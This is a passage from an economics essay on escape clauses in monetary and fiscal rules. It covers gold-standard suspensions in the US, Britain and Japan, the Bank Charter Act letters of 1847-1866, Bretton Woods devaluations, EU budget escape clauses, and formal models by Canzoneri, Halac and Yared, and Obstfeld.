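Here a is the probability that the country will have returned to gold by then, and P′ is the price of a gold dollar if it has not. An expected value of 93 cents corresponds to a price of about $1.08. That implies investors saw about a 60 percent chance of a return if they thought a gold dollar would otherwise cost $1.20, and about an 80 percent chance if they thought it would cost $1.40. Bond yields alone can't distinguish a likely small loss from an unlikely large one, but in either case many investors doubted a promise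 that Congress had written into law a year earlier.

Historians disagree about how seriously resumption was threatened in 1876. Bordo and Kydland class the Democratic candidate, Samuel Tilden, as a soft-money man, meaning he favoured more paper money. Calomiris calls Tilden a hard-money candidate whose nomination in July removed the threat. The House of Representatives voted in August to postpone resumption, by 106 votes to 86 with 93 abstentions, but Calomiris regards this as a gesture. Tilden lost to Rutherford Hayes by a single electoral vote. The historian Irwin Unger thought a Tilden victory would have changed only the date of resumption.

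The daily price of gold supports the view that the Resumption Act changed expectations. *Greenback-Gold Returns and Expectations of Resumption, 1862-1879* treats the greenback as a floating currency that was expected to return to a fixed value in gold. As people become more confident that it will return, each piece of news should move the price less. Daily price movements did become smaller after the Act passed.

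The return to gold in 1879 did not end the doubts, because debtors began to push for silver as another way to raise prices. From 1890 the Treasury had to buy large amounts of silver with new notes, which it redeemed in gold on demand, and in 1893 people began to drain its gold reserve. Calomiris thinks they mainly feared a short suspension and a small fall in the dollar, and saw a permanent move to silver as unlikely. Even so, at the worst point in June 1893, expected inflation raised annual interest rates by more than 12 percentage points. After fourteen years of convertibility, lenders still took the risk of another suspension into account, even though there was no war to justify one.

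### Britain, 1914 to 1931

Britain never formally suspended the gold standard during the First World War, but from August 1914 until March 1919 the authorities prevented people from converting notes into gold while holding the pound close to its parity with the dollar. When they stopped supporting it, the pound fell from $4.76 to below $3.40 by February 1920. Prices had also risen much more than in the war against Napoleon. Bordo and Kydland suggest that the memory of Britain's return to gold in 1821 may have made lenders willing to finance an even larger share of this war.

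Officials wanted to repeat that success. In 1918 a government committee under Lord Cunliffe recommended an immediate return at the old parity of $4.867, and in early 1920 the Bank of England began to push prices down. The pound was close to parity by December 1922, but the government waited because Germany had stopped paying reparations and French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr. By the end of 1924 the pound was near parity again, and Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced the return on 28 April 1925. Bordo and Schwartz accept this delay as consistent with the rule.

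Smith and Smith, whose 1990 estimates Bordo and Kydland cite, attribute the pound's recovery before the announcement mostly to tight monetary policy and much less to an expected change of regime. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence than American bond yields that markets trusted the promise.

John Maynard Keynes, the best-known opponent of the old parity, argued in 1925 that it made the pound about 10 percent too expensive, so British exporters could compete only by cutting prices and therefore wages. Nobody could lower all wages at once by agreement, so the Bank would have to keep credit tight until unemployment forced one group of workers after another to accept less. Keynes expected coal miners to be among the first. Attachment to the parity was so strong that most other critics in industry, the labour movement and the universities accepted it and objected only to the deflation it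 required.

About a tenth of insured workers were unemployed even in the better years of the late 1920s. Antipa and Chamley blame the 1925 decision partly on a misreading of history. Because the hardship after 1815 had fallen on people without political power, later generations believed the first return had been easy. Antipa and Chamley also cite research by Ben Bernanke, Barry Eichengreen and Peter Temin for the view that the second return prolonged and worsened the Great Depression. By the 1920s most British adults could vote, so a government could no longer impose such hardship as safely as it had a century earlier.

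#### Whether 1931 was a suspension or an abandonment

In the summer of 1931 bank failures spread from Austria to Germany, and investors began to exchange their pounds for gold and foreign currency. On 21 September Parliament suspended the subsection of the 1925 Act that required the Bank to sell gold, but left the parity in the statute. By December the pound had lost about 30 percent of its value against the dollar, and Britain never restored the old parity.

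Britain's 1931 suspension is a poor fit for the conditions in *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule*. The emergency was easy to see, but it was a peacetime financial crisis, and the authorities had contributed to it by choosing an overvalued parity. Britain never returned to gold, and Bordo and Schwartz conclude that by 1931 it had given up rules for discretion.

This verdict relies partly on hindsight, because in September 1931 nobody could be certain the suspension was permanent. The authorities' later actions are better evidence. A government that intends to return to the old parity has to bring prices down, as the Bank began to do in 1920. After September 1931 the government promised no date for a return, and by June 1932 the Bank had cut its interest rate to 2 percent, which made going back to $4.867 less likely. An investor could therefore have recognised an abandonment within nine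 months.

Britain could not simply use the wartime exit again, partly because investors' expectations had changed. In the crises of 1890 and 1907 they moved money into London because they were sure the Bank would defend convertibility, but in 1931 they moved it out. Bordo and Schwartz argue that governments between the wars could not safely invoke the escape clause, because people no longer believed the old parity would be restored, and a suspension would only have set off further withdrawals. The international system was also weaker. Bordo and Kydland note that the United States and France kept accumulating gold without letting their prices rise, which pushed prices down elsewhere.

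Japan had a similar experience over a shorter period, stopping gold exports in 1917 and returning to its pre-war parity in January 1930. Speculators did not think the parity would last, so they sold yen for dollars. After heavy gold losses, the government suspended convertibility in December 1931. Japan failed to regain the market's trust even though it had returned at the old parity, the condition Bordo and Schwartz consider essential.

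### Core and peripheral countries

Bordo and Schwartz's survey of 21 countries shows how unusual the British and American record was. Several smaller economies, including the Scandinavian countries, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Australia and Canada, were as faithful to gold before 1914 as the four core countries. Australia stayed on gold through a severe banking crisis in the 1890s, and Japan through its war with Russia. Countries in Latin America and southern Europe were much less faithful.

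| Country | Main periods of gold convertibility before 1914 | What ended them |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1867–76, 1883–85, 1899–1914 | Unrest and deficits; a financial crisis after heavy spending; the First World War |
| Brazil | 1888–89, 1906–14 | A revolution; falling export prices and the First World War |
| Chile | 1895–98 | Rumours of war and a run on the banks |
| Greece | 1885, 1910–14 | Gold outflows within months; the First World War |
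| Italy | 1883–94 | Deficits and unlawful issues of banknotes |
| Portugal | 1854–91 | The end of foreign lending |

Spain converted its notes into both gold and silver until 1883 and never adopted a gold standard afterwards. Until 1914, these countries mostly left gold for reasons that the wartime exception did not cover, and they often returned at a new parity. Brazil went back to gold in 1906 to stop its currency from rising, because a stronger currency hurt coffee and rubber exporters. The British government did nearly the reverse, making exporters bear the cost of restoring the pound's old value.

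Italy is harder to classify. Its currency was convertible for only 14 of the 52 years before the First World War, but it often behaved as though it were on gold. From 1883 to 1894 Italy promised convertibility, but the government's finances deteriorated, banks issued more notes than the law allowed, and in practice holders could get only silver. After 1902 it followed the discipline of the gold standard without promising convertibility, and the fall in its borrowing costs suggests that a government with sound finances could win trust without that promise.

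Legal protection was also less reliable than it looked. At the first serious emergency, in 1914, Sweden's central bank made its notes inconvertible without the two parliamentary votes that the constitution required. Sweden still kept its promise, returning to gold at the old parity in 1924.

#### Did the rule create stability, or did stable countries keep the rule?

Countries that followed the rule had lower inflation, and usually smaller budget deficits, than countries that did not. Bordo and Schwartz compared a group of eleven leading industrial countries, nine of which had followed the rule, with the other ten countries in their survey, three of which had. The rule may not be the reason the countries that followed it did better. Bordo and Schwartz acknowledge that these countries may have been able to follow it because they were more stable to begin with.

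They tried to separate the two explanations by estimating the shocks each economy suffered. Using annual data on output and prices, they classed a disturbance as a supply shock if it changed output permanently, and as a demand shock if its effect on output faded. A supply shock might be a new technology or a lasting loss of farmland, while demand shocks often come from government policy. If the rule caused the difference in performance, one would hope to find similar supply shocks in both groups.

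Before 1914, most of the leading countries had substantially smaller shocks of both kinds than countries that exported coffee, nitrate or copper. These exporters depended on world prices they couldn't control, and a collapse in those prices cut their tax revenue and gold supply together. A clause that excused suspension only in war left out the emergencies they were most likely to face.

But calm conditions can't fully explain why the core countries kept convertibility, because their supply shocks were more than twice as large under the gold standard as after the Second World War. These estimates assume that only supply shocks change output permanently. Bordo and Schwartz advise caution because a long slump in demand can also reduce output permanently. They conclude that the countries that followed the rule had a head start, because they had already industrialised, their economies were more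 diverse, and their politics were stable and dominated by groups that benefited from steady money.

After Argentina suspended convertibility in 1885, new British lending to the country fell at first but then boomed from 1886 to 1889, while the currency was still inconvertible. Investors seem to have cared more about Argentina's land and railways than about its promise of convertibility. The boom ended in default in 1890, which suggests that they should have paid more attention to the government's budget.

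The selection problem also affects the three long suspensions, since Britain and the Union won their wars. A victorious government can cut military spending and doesn't have to pay an indemnity. France is an exception, because it returned to the old parity by 1878 despite losing to Prussia and paying a large indemnity. But the franc had never fallen far, so France didn't need deep deflation. Britain after 1815 and the United States after 1865 did, and even these governments, which had among the best records, put off the return when it became painful, though they kept the old parity as their target.

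## What counts as an emergency and who decides

War was a good trigger for suspending the gold standard because a government could hardly fake one. Most emergencies that governments have cited since are harder to check. A finance minister can claim that a panic has begun, or that the currency is hopelessly overvalued, to get out of an inconvenient promise. The first defences against such abuse are the wording of the trigger and the choice of who decides whether the event has happened.

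An escape clause should define in advance the event that triggers it, and the event should be one that outsiders can observe independently and the government cannot cause. Many triggers meet only some of these requirements. A fall in gold reserves below 40 percent of the note issue is visible and precise, but a central bank can cause it by printing notes. A sudden drop in the public's demand for money is outside the central bank's control, but nobody can observe it directly.

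*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) cites a German budget clause whose trigger became more precise. Until 2010 the government could exceed its borrowing limit if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a phrase that could fit almost any recession. The later wording covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and have a major effect on its finances. Parliament must approve both the exit and a plan to repay the extra debt, but this is a fairly weak check because a governing coalition usually controls parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court was a stronger check in November 2023, when it struck down the government's transfer to a climate fund of €60 billion in borrowing rights that parliament had approved for the pandemic, partly because the government had not shown how the spending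 related to that emergency.

### The Bank Charter Act and the letters of 1847, 1857 and 1866

Banking panics threatened the gold standard more often than any other emergency except war. Bordo and Kydland suggest that panics may have been another contingency in the rule, because a temporary limit on converting banknotes and deposits can slow a run. Britain instead kept its notes convertible and relaxed a law that limited how many the Bank of England could issue.

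Parliament had passed that law, the Bank Charter Act, in 1844 to protect convertibility. The Bank could issue up to £14 million of notes against government debt and other securities, and every note beyond that needed gold or silver behind it. The Act also split the Bank into an Issue Department, which held the metal and issued the notes, and a Banking Department, which took deposits and made loans. The Banking Department could lend only the notes it had in reserve, so in a panic it could run out while the Issue Department still had plenty of gold.

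The Act deliberately had no escape clause. London bankers had asked for one to make the limit easier to suspend when money was very scarce. Samuel Jones Loyd, a leading advocate of the Act, replied that this was exactly when the limit mattered, so the clause would make the Act useless. He accepted that a crisis might come that no law could provide for. He thought ministers should then act on their own responsibility and answer to Parliament afterwards, a view he took from the politician William Huskisson. Sir Charles Wood, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, read out both men's arguments in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Commercial Distress*, because by then he had done what they described. In effect, Jones Loyd wanted an unwritten escape clause that specified who would decide but not what counted as an emergency.

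Ministers used this unwritten exit three times in the next twenty-two years, each time by writing to the Bank.

| | 1847 | 1857 | 1866 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Merchants and London bankers | The Bank of England | London bankers and the Bank |
| Minimum interest rate | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Did the Bank exceed the note limit? | No | Yes, by about £2 million | No |

In 1847 Britain was paying for huge grain imports and a railway boom at the same time. The price of grain halved between May and September, and grain merchants began to fail, followed by other firms. On 20 October Wood told a deputation from Liverpool that the government would not relax the Act. Five days later he and the Prime Minister, Lord John Russell, signed a letter relaxing it. The Spectator of 30 October reported that London bankers, including Baron de Rothschild, had met Russell two days before the letter, and that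 the cabinet had met the next day.

The letter recommended that the Bank lend more freely, at no less than 8 percent. If this took the Bank over its limit, ministers would ask Parliament for an indemnity, an act excusing the breach. Ministers also wanted any extra profit to go to the public. The panic ended almost at once and the Bank never exceeded the limit, so they did not need the indemnity. George Hudson, a railway promoter and member of Parliament, later estimated that frightened holders had locked away £8 million in notes and brought them out as soon as the letter appeared.

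Opponents of the Act took this as proof that it had caused the panic. One of them argued in a debate recorded in Hansard that if taking off a boot cures a pain in the foot, the boot must have been too tight. Wood thought the failures came from overtrading and that the panic only made things worse. The two views are partly compatible. Firms that had lent recklessly would have failed anyway, but other people hoarded notes because they feared the Bank would run out, and the letter removed that fear.

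#### Whether expecting a letter weakened the Act

Parliament left the Bank Charter Act in force after the crisis of 1847, but people now knew that ministers would relax it if a panic became bad enough. Newspapers of every party had concluded that the Act was finished, and the Standard called it "effectually repealed". Some investors even thought the government was ready to suspend convertibility, although it had said in its letter that it would maintain convertibility.

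By 1857 some people were counting on a rescue. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Bank Issues Indemnity Bill*, Hudson said that his constituents in Sunderland "knew it must come" and that he had looked for the letter in the newspapers every morning. He added that Sunderland's traders had seen the crisis coming and cut back their business, so few of them suffered. Hudson had every reason to praise his own voters, but his account at least shows that expecting a rescue did not have to make people careless, since nobody knew when it would arrive or which firms would last until then.

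Uncertainty about when the letter would come also did damage. Another member, Vance, complained that a day's difference decided which firms survived, and that the survivors were not necessarily sounder than the firms that had just failed. Sir Henry Willoughby described a man on the Stock Exchange who expected trouble and borrowed £200,000 at rates that rose from 6.5 to 8 percent, when the usual rate was 6. Such borrowing left less money for everyone else and brought the crisis closer.

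The letters probably did little to weaken the Act in ordinary times. Vance quoted the Governor of the Bank as testifying that the Bank would have raised interest rates in just the same way without the Act. If he was right, the note limit had little influence on the Bank outside a panic, and expecting a letter could not have reduced that influence much. During a panic, people could now expect ministers to lift the limit. But the Bank kept its more important promise, to convert its notes into gold, throughout all three crises.

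Members also disagreed in 1857 about who should hold the power to relax the Act. Willoughby wanted a formal order from the Queen in Council instead of a letter from two ministers. Vance and Hudson would have given the power to the Bank, which could act faster. Vance admitted that the Bank did not want the power, because under the existing arrangement it could blame the government if things went wrong. One advantage of leaving the decision to ministers was that the Bank could not exempt itself from the Act. Parliament's indemnity allowed the Bank to exceed its note limit for nearly three months, provided that it kept its interest rate at 10 percent.

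In May 1866 the failure of Overend, Gurney and Company, a large London lender, set off another panic and led to a third letter. The Bank again had to charge at least 10 percent, and it kept that rate for more than three months. *How Mr. Gladstone's Bank Letter of 1866 Procured a Loan*, a polemic by Karl Marx, argued that the letter had prolonged the worst effects of the Act, since ordinary merchants and manufacturers had to pay 15 to 20 percent. Marx claimed that the Bank kept within its note limit by borrowing notes from friendly bankers in the evening and reissuing them in the morning, while its reserve fell to nothing. He wanted to discredit William Gladstone, then Chancellor, so his account may be unreliable. But his complaint points to a real weakness in the letters, which set terms for exceeding the note limit but gave no date or test for ending the high rate.

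### Fundamental disequilibrium

The countries that met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944 tried to write down the escape clause that the gold standard had left unwritten. Each member of the new International Monetary Fund (IMF) declared a parity in gold or US dollars and could change it only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium". Such a change was a realignment rather than a suspension, because nobody expected the old parity to return.

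The IMF's founding articles did not define "fundamental disequilibrium". Roughly, it meant that a country could keep its parity only through lasting unemployment, trade restrictions or unsustainable borrowing. A temporary deficit was not supposed to count, and the IMF could lend to a country until the deficit passed. Nobody could tell with confidence which kind of deficit a country had until years later.

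Under the Bretton Woods system, the IMF judged the changes in parity that members proposed, but it could not propose a new parity itself. A member could move its parity by up to 10 percent from the original level after consulting the IMF, which could not object. Larger changes needed the IMF's agreement, and it had to answer within 72 hours if the total change was no more than 20 percent. It had to agree if it was satisfied that the change was necessary, and it could not refuse because it disliked the country's social or political policies. A government whose own inflation had made its currency too expensive could therefore devalue. If a member ignored the IMF's objection, the IMF could refuse to lend to it, as it did with France after a disputed devaluation in 1948.

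This mattered in 1949, when American officials thought the pound was overvalued well before the British government would admit it. Britain was losing reserves, but Sir Stafford Cripps, the Chancellor, repeatedly denied that he would devalue. On 18 September he cut the pound from $4.03 to $2.80, a fall of 30.5 percent. The IMF agreed to the change after only a day or so to consider it. Many other countries devalued within days, and the IMF gave those decisions little scrutiny too.

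Britain waited even longer the next time. The Labour government that took office in October 1964 inherited a large external deficit and decided at once to keep the pound at $2.80. Over the next three years it taxed imports, froze wages and borrowed heavily from the IMF and foreign central banks. On 18 November 1967 it devalued the pound to $2.40, a fall of 14.3 percent, and the IMF again agreed almost immediately. The IMF had helped Britain treat the deficit as temporary by lending to it, and then accepted that the disequilibrium was fundamental.

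The vague trigger, "fundamental disequilibrium", did little to stop governments from leaving a parity. In sterling's case, the government devalued too late rather than too often. A minister who admitted to a fundamental disequilibrium would have given every trader a reason to sell the currency, so ministers had to deny it until the day they devalued. Traders had no definition to apply, so they watched the reserves. Someone who sold £1 million at $2.80 and bought it back at $2.40 made $400,000. If the parity held, the same trader lost only interest and dealing costs.

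A precise definition would not have solved this problem. If the articles had allowed devaluation whenever reserves fell below a certain figure, traders would have sold the currency as reserves approached it, and their sales would have pushed reserves below it. Under the gold standard, investors who foresaw a suspension had less reason to sell, because they could expect the old parity to return. A trigger announced in advance is therefore better suited to a temporary suspension than to a permanent change of parity. The delays of 1949 and 1967 had other causes besides vague wording. Governments valued the parity for its prestige, and Britain worried about the foreign countries that held their savings in pounds.

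### The budget rules behind the euro

Countries that share the euro have no exchange rates with one another to change. They have instead promised to limit their borrowing, because one government's debt crisis could force the others to rescue it or push the European Central Bank into financing it. The main limits are 3 percent of national income for the annual deficit and 60 percent for total debt.

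Halac and Yared (2014) contrast formal escape clauses with how France and Germany abandoned the European Union (EU) deficit rules in 2003. Both countries had broken the deficit limit, and EU finance ministers declined to take the next step towards penalties. Those ministers represented governments that might one day want the same treatment.

In 2011 the EU added a general escape clause to its budget rules for a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole. It first used the clause in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed much of the economy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed using it on 20 March, and finance ministers agreed three days later. Governments could then depart from their normal budget targets as long as they did not endanger their finances in the medium term. The clause set no numerical limit on these departures.

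The emergency was obvious in 2020, but deciding when it had ended was harder. In March 2021 the Commission announced that its main test would be whether output had returned to its level of late 2019. Output had done so by the end of 2021. In May 2022 the Commission nevertheless recommended keeping the clause active through 2023, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, high energy prices and disrupted supplies. These problems were serious, but they were not the severe downturn that had triggered the clause. The clause lapsed at the end of 2023, and in July 2024 the finance ministers found that seven countries, including France and Italy, had excessive deficits.

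The EU's 2024 fiscal rules limited each use of the general escape clause to a year, with extensions of up to a year, and added a clause for single countries. A government can ask to use the new clause if exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major impact on its public finances. The Commission assesses the request, and the EU's finance ministers decide.

In March 2025 the Commission invited all member countries to use the national clause to spend more on defence. A country that does so can exceed its normal spending path by up to 1.5 percent of national income a year from 2025 to 2028, to cover the increase in its defence spending since 2021. The finance ministers approved fifteen countries in July 2025, among them Poland, Greece, Finland and the Baltic states. Germany became the sixteenth in October. France, Italy and Spain had not applied by then. Permission to borrow more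 was of limited use to France and Italy, which have large debts, if lenders would charge them higher interest.

Defence is an awkward fit for an emergency clause. Everyone can see the war in Ukraine, and EU governments did not cause it, but each government chooses how much to spend on its army. The threat has no obvious end date, but permission to borrow stops in 2028. Governments that have hired soldiers and ordered equipment will then have to raise taxes, cut other spending or ask for more time. The Commission also assessed requests that it had encouraged. The ceiling of 1.5 percent improves on 2020 because it limits the damage even if the Commission is too lenient.

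### How much can outsiders check?

Economists have approached these problems by asking what outsiders can verify. Flood and Isard recommended a mix of rule and discretion, which needs a rule simple enough that the public can easily check it and see when policymakers depart from it.

Many central banks in the 1970s and 1980s had loosely defined rules. They announced ranges for money growth instead of single figures, switched from one measure of money to another, or set several targets that they could not hit together. Flood and Isard thought that openly allowing exceptions would make it politically easier to define the rule more strictly. They also wanted central bankers whose priorities closely matched the public's, so that they would override the rule when the public would want them to. The economist Kenneth Rogoff had recommended appointing people who cared more about inflation than the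 public did, which makes sense if central bankers always have discretion, but Flood and Isard proposed a rule for normal times.

Flood and Isard leave the trigger rather open. They take "abnormal" to mean a large and poorly understood shock, but suggest that an override might also be justified when inflation or output has drifted too far from its intended course. This second trigger is easier to abuse because a central bank can cause the drift through its own mistakes. They admit that society would have to think carefully about the definition, and they rely on the choice of officials and a penalty for overriding the rule to make up for the definition's vagueness.

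#### Private information and caps

Canzoneri (1985), in *Monetary policy games and the role of private information*, explains why a central bank's own judgement makes a poor trigger for an escape clause. Suppose inflation equals the growth of money minus the growth in people's demand for it. The central bank forecasts that demand will grow by 3 percent and lets the money supply grow by the same amount. If demand doesn't grow, inflation is 3 percent. The public sees the inflation but not the forecast, so it can't tell an honest mistake from a deliberate surprise.

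If a rule allowed more money whenever the central bank forecast higher demand, the bank could always use such a forecast as an excuse. The public could treat all inflation above a certain level as cheating and expect high inflation for some time afterwards. This would discourage cheating, but it would also punish an honest central bank that had bad luck. Flood and Isard note that the private information Canzoneri describes includes how officials reached their decision as well as what they knew about the economy. Publishing the economic data would therefore not fully solve the problem.

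Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, looked for the best rule when the central bank has information that nobody else can check. They found that it is a legal cap on inflation, below which the bank can do as it likes. A cap is enough because the bank is always tempted to set inflation too high, never too low. With a cap of 4 percent, a bank that privately knows 2 percent would be best might still choose 3, and society accepts this so that the bank can use what it knows. The more severe the temptation, the lower the cap should be, and if it is severe enough, the bank should have no discretion at all.

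The great advantage of a cap is that nobody has to decide whether there is an emergency, because the public only needs to observe inflation. But a cap constrains the bank most in the circumstances for which people want an escape clause. If 8 percent inflation would be best after some disaster, the bank must still stop at 4 percent.

The case for a fixed cap also depends on how expectations work. In Athey and colleagues' example, unemployment depends on current inflation compared with what people expected for the same period. Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara (2017), in *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model*, assume instead that today's inflation depends partly on the inflation people expect next year, as most models at central banks do. The best rule then has a floor as well as a cap, and both move with the inflation that the central bank promised in the previous period.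 If the range must stay fixed, Waki and colleagues find that it should be wide enough never to restrict the bank.

#### A limit with a verified exit

Canzoneri's problem is less severe if someone can check the facts, even at a cost. Halac and Yared analyse a government that knows how much spending is needed but always wants to spend somewhat more than society would like. Society can pay for an audit to reveal the need. When audits are cheap enough and worth using at all, the best design is a limit with an escape clause. The government spends freely up to the limit. To spend more, it can request an audit, and if the need is great enough, it may spend the amount that is best for society. A government that asks without good reason is punished, for example by having to spend less.

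The simplest case is a government that always wants to borrow as much as it can. Suppose over ten years it needs to borrow 1 percent of national income in each of three years, 2 percent in each of another three, 3 percent in each of three more, and 12 percent in one year of disaster. The harm from borrowing the wrong amount is the square of the error, so borrowing 3 percent when 1 percent is needed does 4 points of harm. Without audits, the government borrows up to the limit every year. The best limit is then the average need, 3 percent, and the total harm is 96 points, 81 of them from the disaster year.

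Now suppose the government can exceed the limit if an audit confirms a need of 12 percent. The disaster no longer affects the choice of limit, which can fall to 2 percent. The harm in the other nine years drops from 15 points to 6, and the harm in the disaster year disappears. If an audit adds 10 points of harm, the total is 16 instead of 96. The table compares other designs.

| Needs that qualify for the exit | Limit in other years | Total cost if an audit costs 1 | If it costs 10 | If it costs 100 |
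|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 96 | 96 | **96** |
| 12% | 2% | 7 | **16** | 106 |
| 3% or more | 1.5% | **5.5** | 41.5 | 401.5 |
| 2% or more | 1% | 7 | 70 | 700 |
| Every need | No limit needed | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The cheaper audits are, the wider the escape clause should be, but if they are very expensive there should be no escape clause. Auditing every year is never the best choice, however cheap audits become, because in the years of lowest need society can set the limit at 1 percent and save the cost of checking. The example also shows that an escape clause can make the ordinary limit stricter, because that limit no longer has to leave room for disasters.

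In Halac and Yared's general model, the government wants to spend more than society does, but not without limit. If audits are moderately expensive, it can then be better to audit only middling claims and approve the largest ones unchecked. This design is hard to carry out because society must let some governments overspend even after an audit reveals their true needs. Otherwise, they would avoid the audit by claiming even more. If society can't resist cutting their spending once it knows the facts, the ordinary limit with an escape clause is again the best design whenever audits are worth using.

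Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, find the same structure in the rules of world trade. A government can set any tariff below an agreed ceiling without explanation, but has to show that circumstances justify a higher one before imposing it.

Halac and Yared assume that an audit reveals the true need perfectly. They expect similar results from audits that are accurate enough, but a vague trigger can make an audit very inaccurate. Suppose that once in the example's ten years, the auditor mistakes a need of 3 percent for a disaster and lets the government borrow 12 percent. With audits at 10 points each, the total rises from 16 to 106, which is worse than having no exit. The IMF ran this risk when it had about a day to judge whether a country was in disequilibrium, a term that had not been defined.

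The model also has society itself do the checking, and society is harmed by a wrong decision. EU finance ministers, by contrast, rule on one another's requests and may need the same favour later. Even a cheap audit with a clear trigger is of little use if the auditor would rather not find out that a claim is false.

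## When a rule with an exit beats both a rigid rule and free choice

Even with a clear trigger and an honest auditor, a promise may be better without an exit. Members of the European Monetary System had to decide around 1990 whether to keep one. They had pegged their currencies to one another but could still realign them, and they were debating how quickly to move to a single currency, which would end realignments. Obstfeld built a model to compare a rigid peg, a freely chosen exchange rate, and a peg with an exit. A peg with a well-designed exit can beat both alternatives, but people who know that a devaluation is possible ask for higher wages even in years when it doesn't happen.

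### The model

The model describes a small country that buys and sells a single good at a fixed world price. If the currency loses 1 percent of its value, domestic prices rise by 1 percent, so depreciation and inflation are the same thing. Each period has three steps:

1. Workers and firms agree on a wage, which rises in line with the depreciation they expect.
2. A shock hits employment.
3. The government observes the shock and sets the exchange rate. Firms then hire as many people as they want at the agreed wage.

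Wages can't respond to the shock, but an unexpected depreciation can offset it by lowering real wages. The model needs only a few symbols:

- x is the depreciation that the government chooses.
- φ is the depreciation that workers and firms expected when they agreed on wages.
- u is the employment shock, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². A positive u lowers employment.
- k is the standing employment shortfall, which exists even without a shock.
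- α is the weight on employment, and θ is the weight on inflation.

Obstfeld measures k and u by the fall in real wages that would make up for them. If k is 0.75 percent, real wages would have to be 0.75 percent lower for employment to reach the government's target in an ordinary period. Flood and Isard's model has a similar shortfall, which they suggest could come from unemployment benefits, income tax, or wage bargaining that favours people who already have jobs.

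The loss to society in one period is:

L = α(k + u + φ − x)² + θx²

The expression in brackets is the employment gap. Expected depreciation widens it by raising wages, and actual depreciation narrows it. Because the gap is squared, one large gap does more harm than several small ones that add up to the same total. Obstfeld treats L as the true loss to society, so the government in this model wants exactly what its citizens want.

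When the government sets the exchange rate, wages are already settled and φ is a given number. The depreciation that minimises L is then:

x = λ(k + u + φ), where λ = α/(α + θ)

λ measures the government's readiness to accommodate. It is 0 for a government that cares only about inflation and 1 for a government that cares only about employment. If λ is 0.5, the government depreciates by half of whatever gap it finds.

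To get a rough idea of realistic values, Obstfeld imagines a fairly patient government that would accept three years of unemployment 2 percentage points above its natural rate to bring inflation down permanently from 1 percent to zero. Such a government sounds determined to fight inflation, yet with α = 3, its λ is about 0.74 if there is no standing shortfall and about 0.5 if k is 1 percent.

### Commitment, discretion and a fixed rate

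Under full commitment, the government binds itself in advance to a formula for responding to every shock. The best formula is x = λu. The government offsets part of each shock and does not try to remove k, so depreciation averages zero and nobody builds it into wages.

Under discretion, the government also tries to reduce k, and workers expect it to. Suppose k is 0.75 percent, λ is 0.5 and workers expect no depreciation. In a period without a shock, the government would depreciate by 0.375 percent. If workers expect 0.375 percent and raise wages to match, the gap grows to 1.125 percent and the government depreciates by about 0.56 percent. Expected and actual depreciation match only at 0.75 percent, and because workers expected it, the depreciation doesn't raise employment. In general, the inflation bias φ satisfies φ = λ(k + φ), so φ = λk/(1 − λ). It equals k when λ is 0.5 and nine times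 k when λ is 0.9.

A fixed rate rules out depreciation altogether. There is no inflation bias, but each shock hits employment with full force.

| Regime | Actual depreciation | Expected depreciation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | λu | 0 | αk² + α(1 − λ)σ² |
| Discretion | λk/(1 − λ) + λu | λk/(1 − λ) | αk²/(1 − λ) + α(1 − λ)σ² |
| Fixed rate | 0 | 0 | αk² + ασ² |

After a bad shock of 1 percent, again with k at 0.75 percent and λ at 0.5, full commitment leads to a depreciation of 0.5 percent and leaves an employment gap of 1.25 percent. Discretion leaves the same gap but requires a depreciation of 1.25 percent. A fixed rate keeps prices stable and leaves a gap of 1.75 percent.

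Full commitment has the lowest loss, but it is the contingent rule that governments find so hard to write down and outsiders find so hard to check. The more practical comparison is between discretion and a fixed rate. Holding the rate fixed gives up the cushioning of shocks, which costs αλσ². Discretion creates the inflation bias, which costs αλk²/(1 − λ). The fixed rate is therefore better exactly when:

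σ² < k²/(1 − λ)

A country should fix its exchange rate if its shocks are small compared with its government's temptation to devalue. That temptation depends on the standing shortfall and on how readily the government accommodates. A government that cares a great deal about jobs therefore has more to gain from a fixed rate than one that cares mostly about inflation. The first government also values the cushioning of a flexible rate more, but its workers expect so much depreciation that the inflation bias outweighs the benefit.

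### Adding a binding escape clause

Most shocks are small, but neither a fixed rate nor discretion makes use of this. A binding escape clause keeps the rate fixed for ordinary shocks and allows discretion only for extreme ones. In its general form, the clause sets two limits for the shock u, beyond which the government may revalue if the shock is unusually good or devalue if it is unusually bad.

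Obstfeld concentrates on devaluation, because in 1991 nobody seriously expected a currency like the Italian lira to be revalued against the German mark, so he needs only one threshold, ū. The government must keep the old rate if u is below ū and may choose any rate otherwise.

Workers don't know which case they will face when they agree on wages. Let p be the probability of a shock large enough to permit exit, and m the average size of such shocks. Workers then expect depreciation of:

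φ = pλ(k + m + φ), which gives φ = λp(k + m)/(1 − λp)

Since p is positive, φ is positive too. In a period when the government keeps the old rate, the employment gap is k + u + φ, compared with k + u under a rigid peg. Wages have risen in anticipation of a devaluation that didn't happen, so firms hire fewer people. This drawback of an exit is easy to miss because it occurs mostly in periods when the exit looks irrelevant. Economists call such effects a peso problem, after the Mexican peso, which lenders had for years expected to fall before Mexico devalued it in 1976.

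The exit cannot raise average employment, because workers' expectations are correct on average. It moves employment from quiet periods to bad ones. This still helps because the loss depends on the square of the gap between employment and its target, so a job saved in a slump counts for more than one lost in a quiet period.

Italy may show how expected devaluation can hurt an economy even while its currency's parity holds. Italy kept its parity in the European Monetary System throughout 1989, yet its unit labour costs rose by 6.3 percent, against an average of 2.6 percent in the European Community. The Italian government paid 12.7 percent interest on three-month bills, while banks lent to one another for three months at 9.3 percent in France and 7.1 percent in Germany. Italian unemployment was 12.0 percent, compared with a Community average of 9.6 percent. Expected devaluation is only one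 possible reason for these differences. Obstfeld notes that Italy's large and growing public debt also hurt its credibility.

### Where to put the threshold

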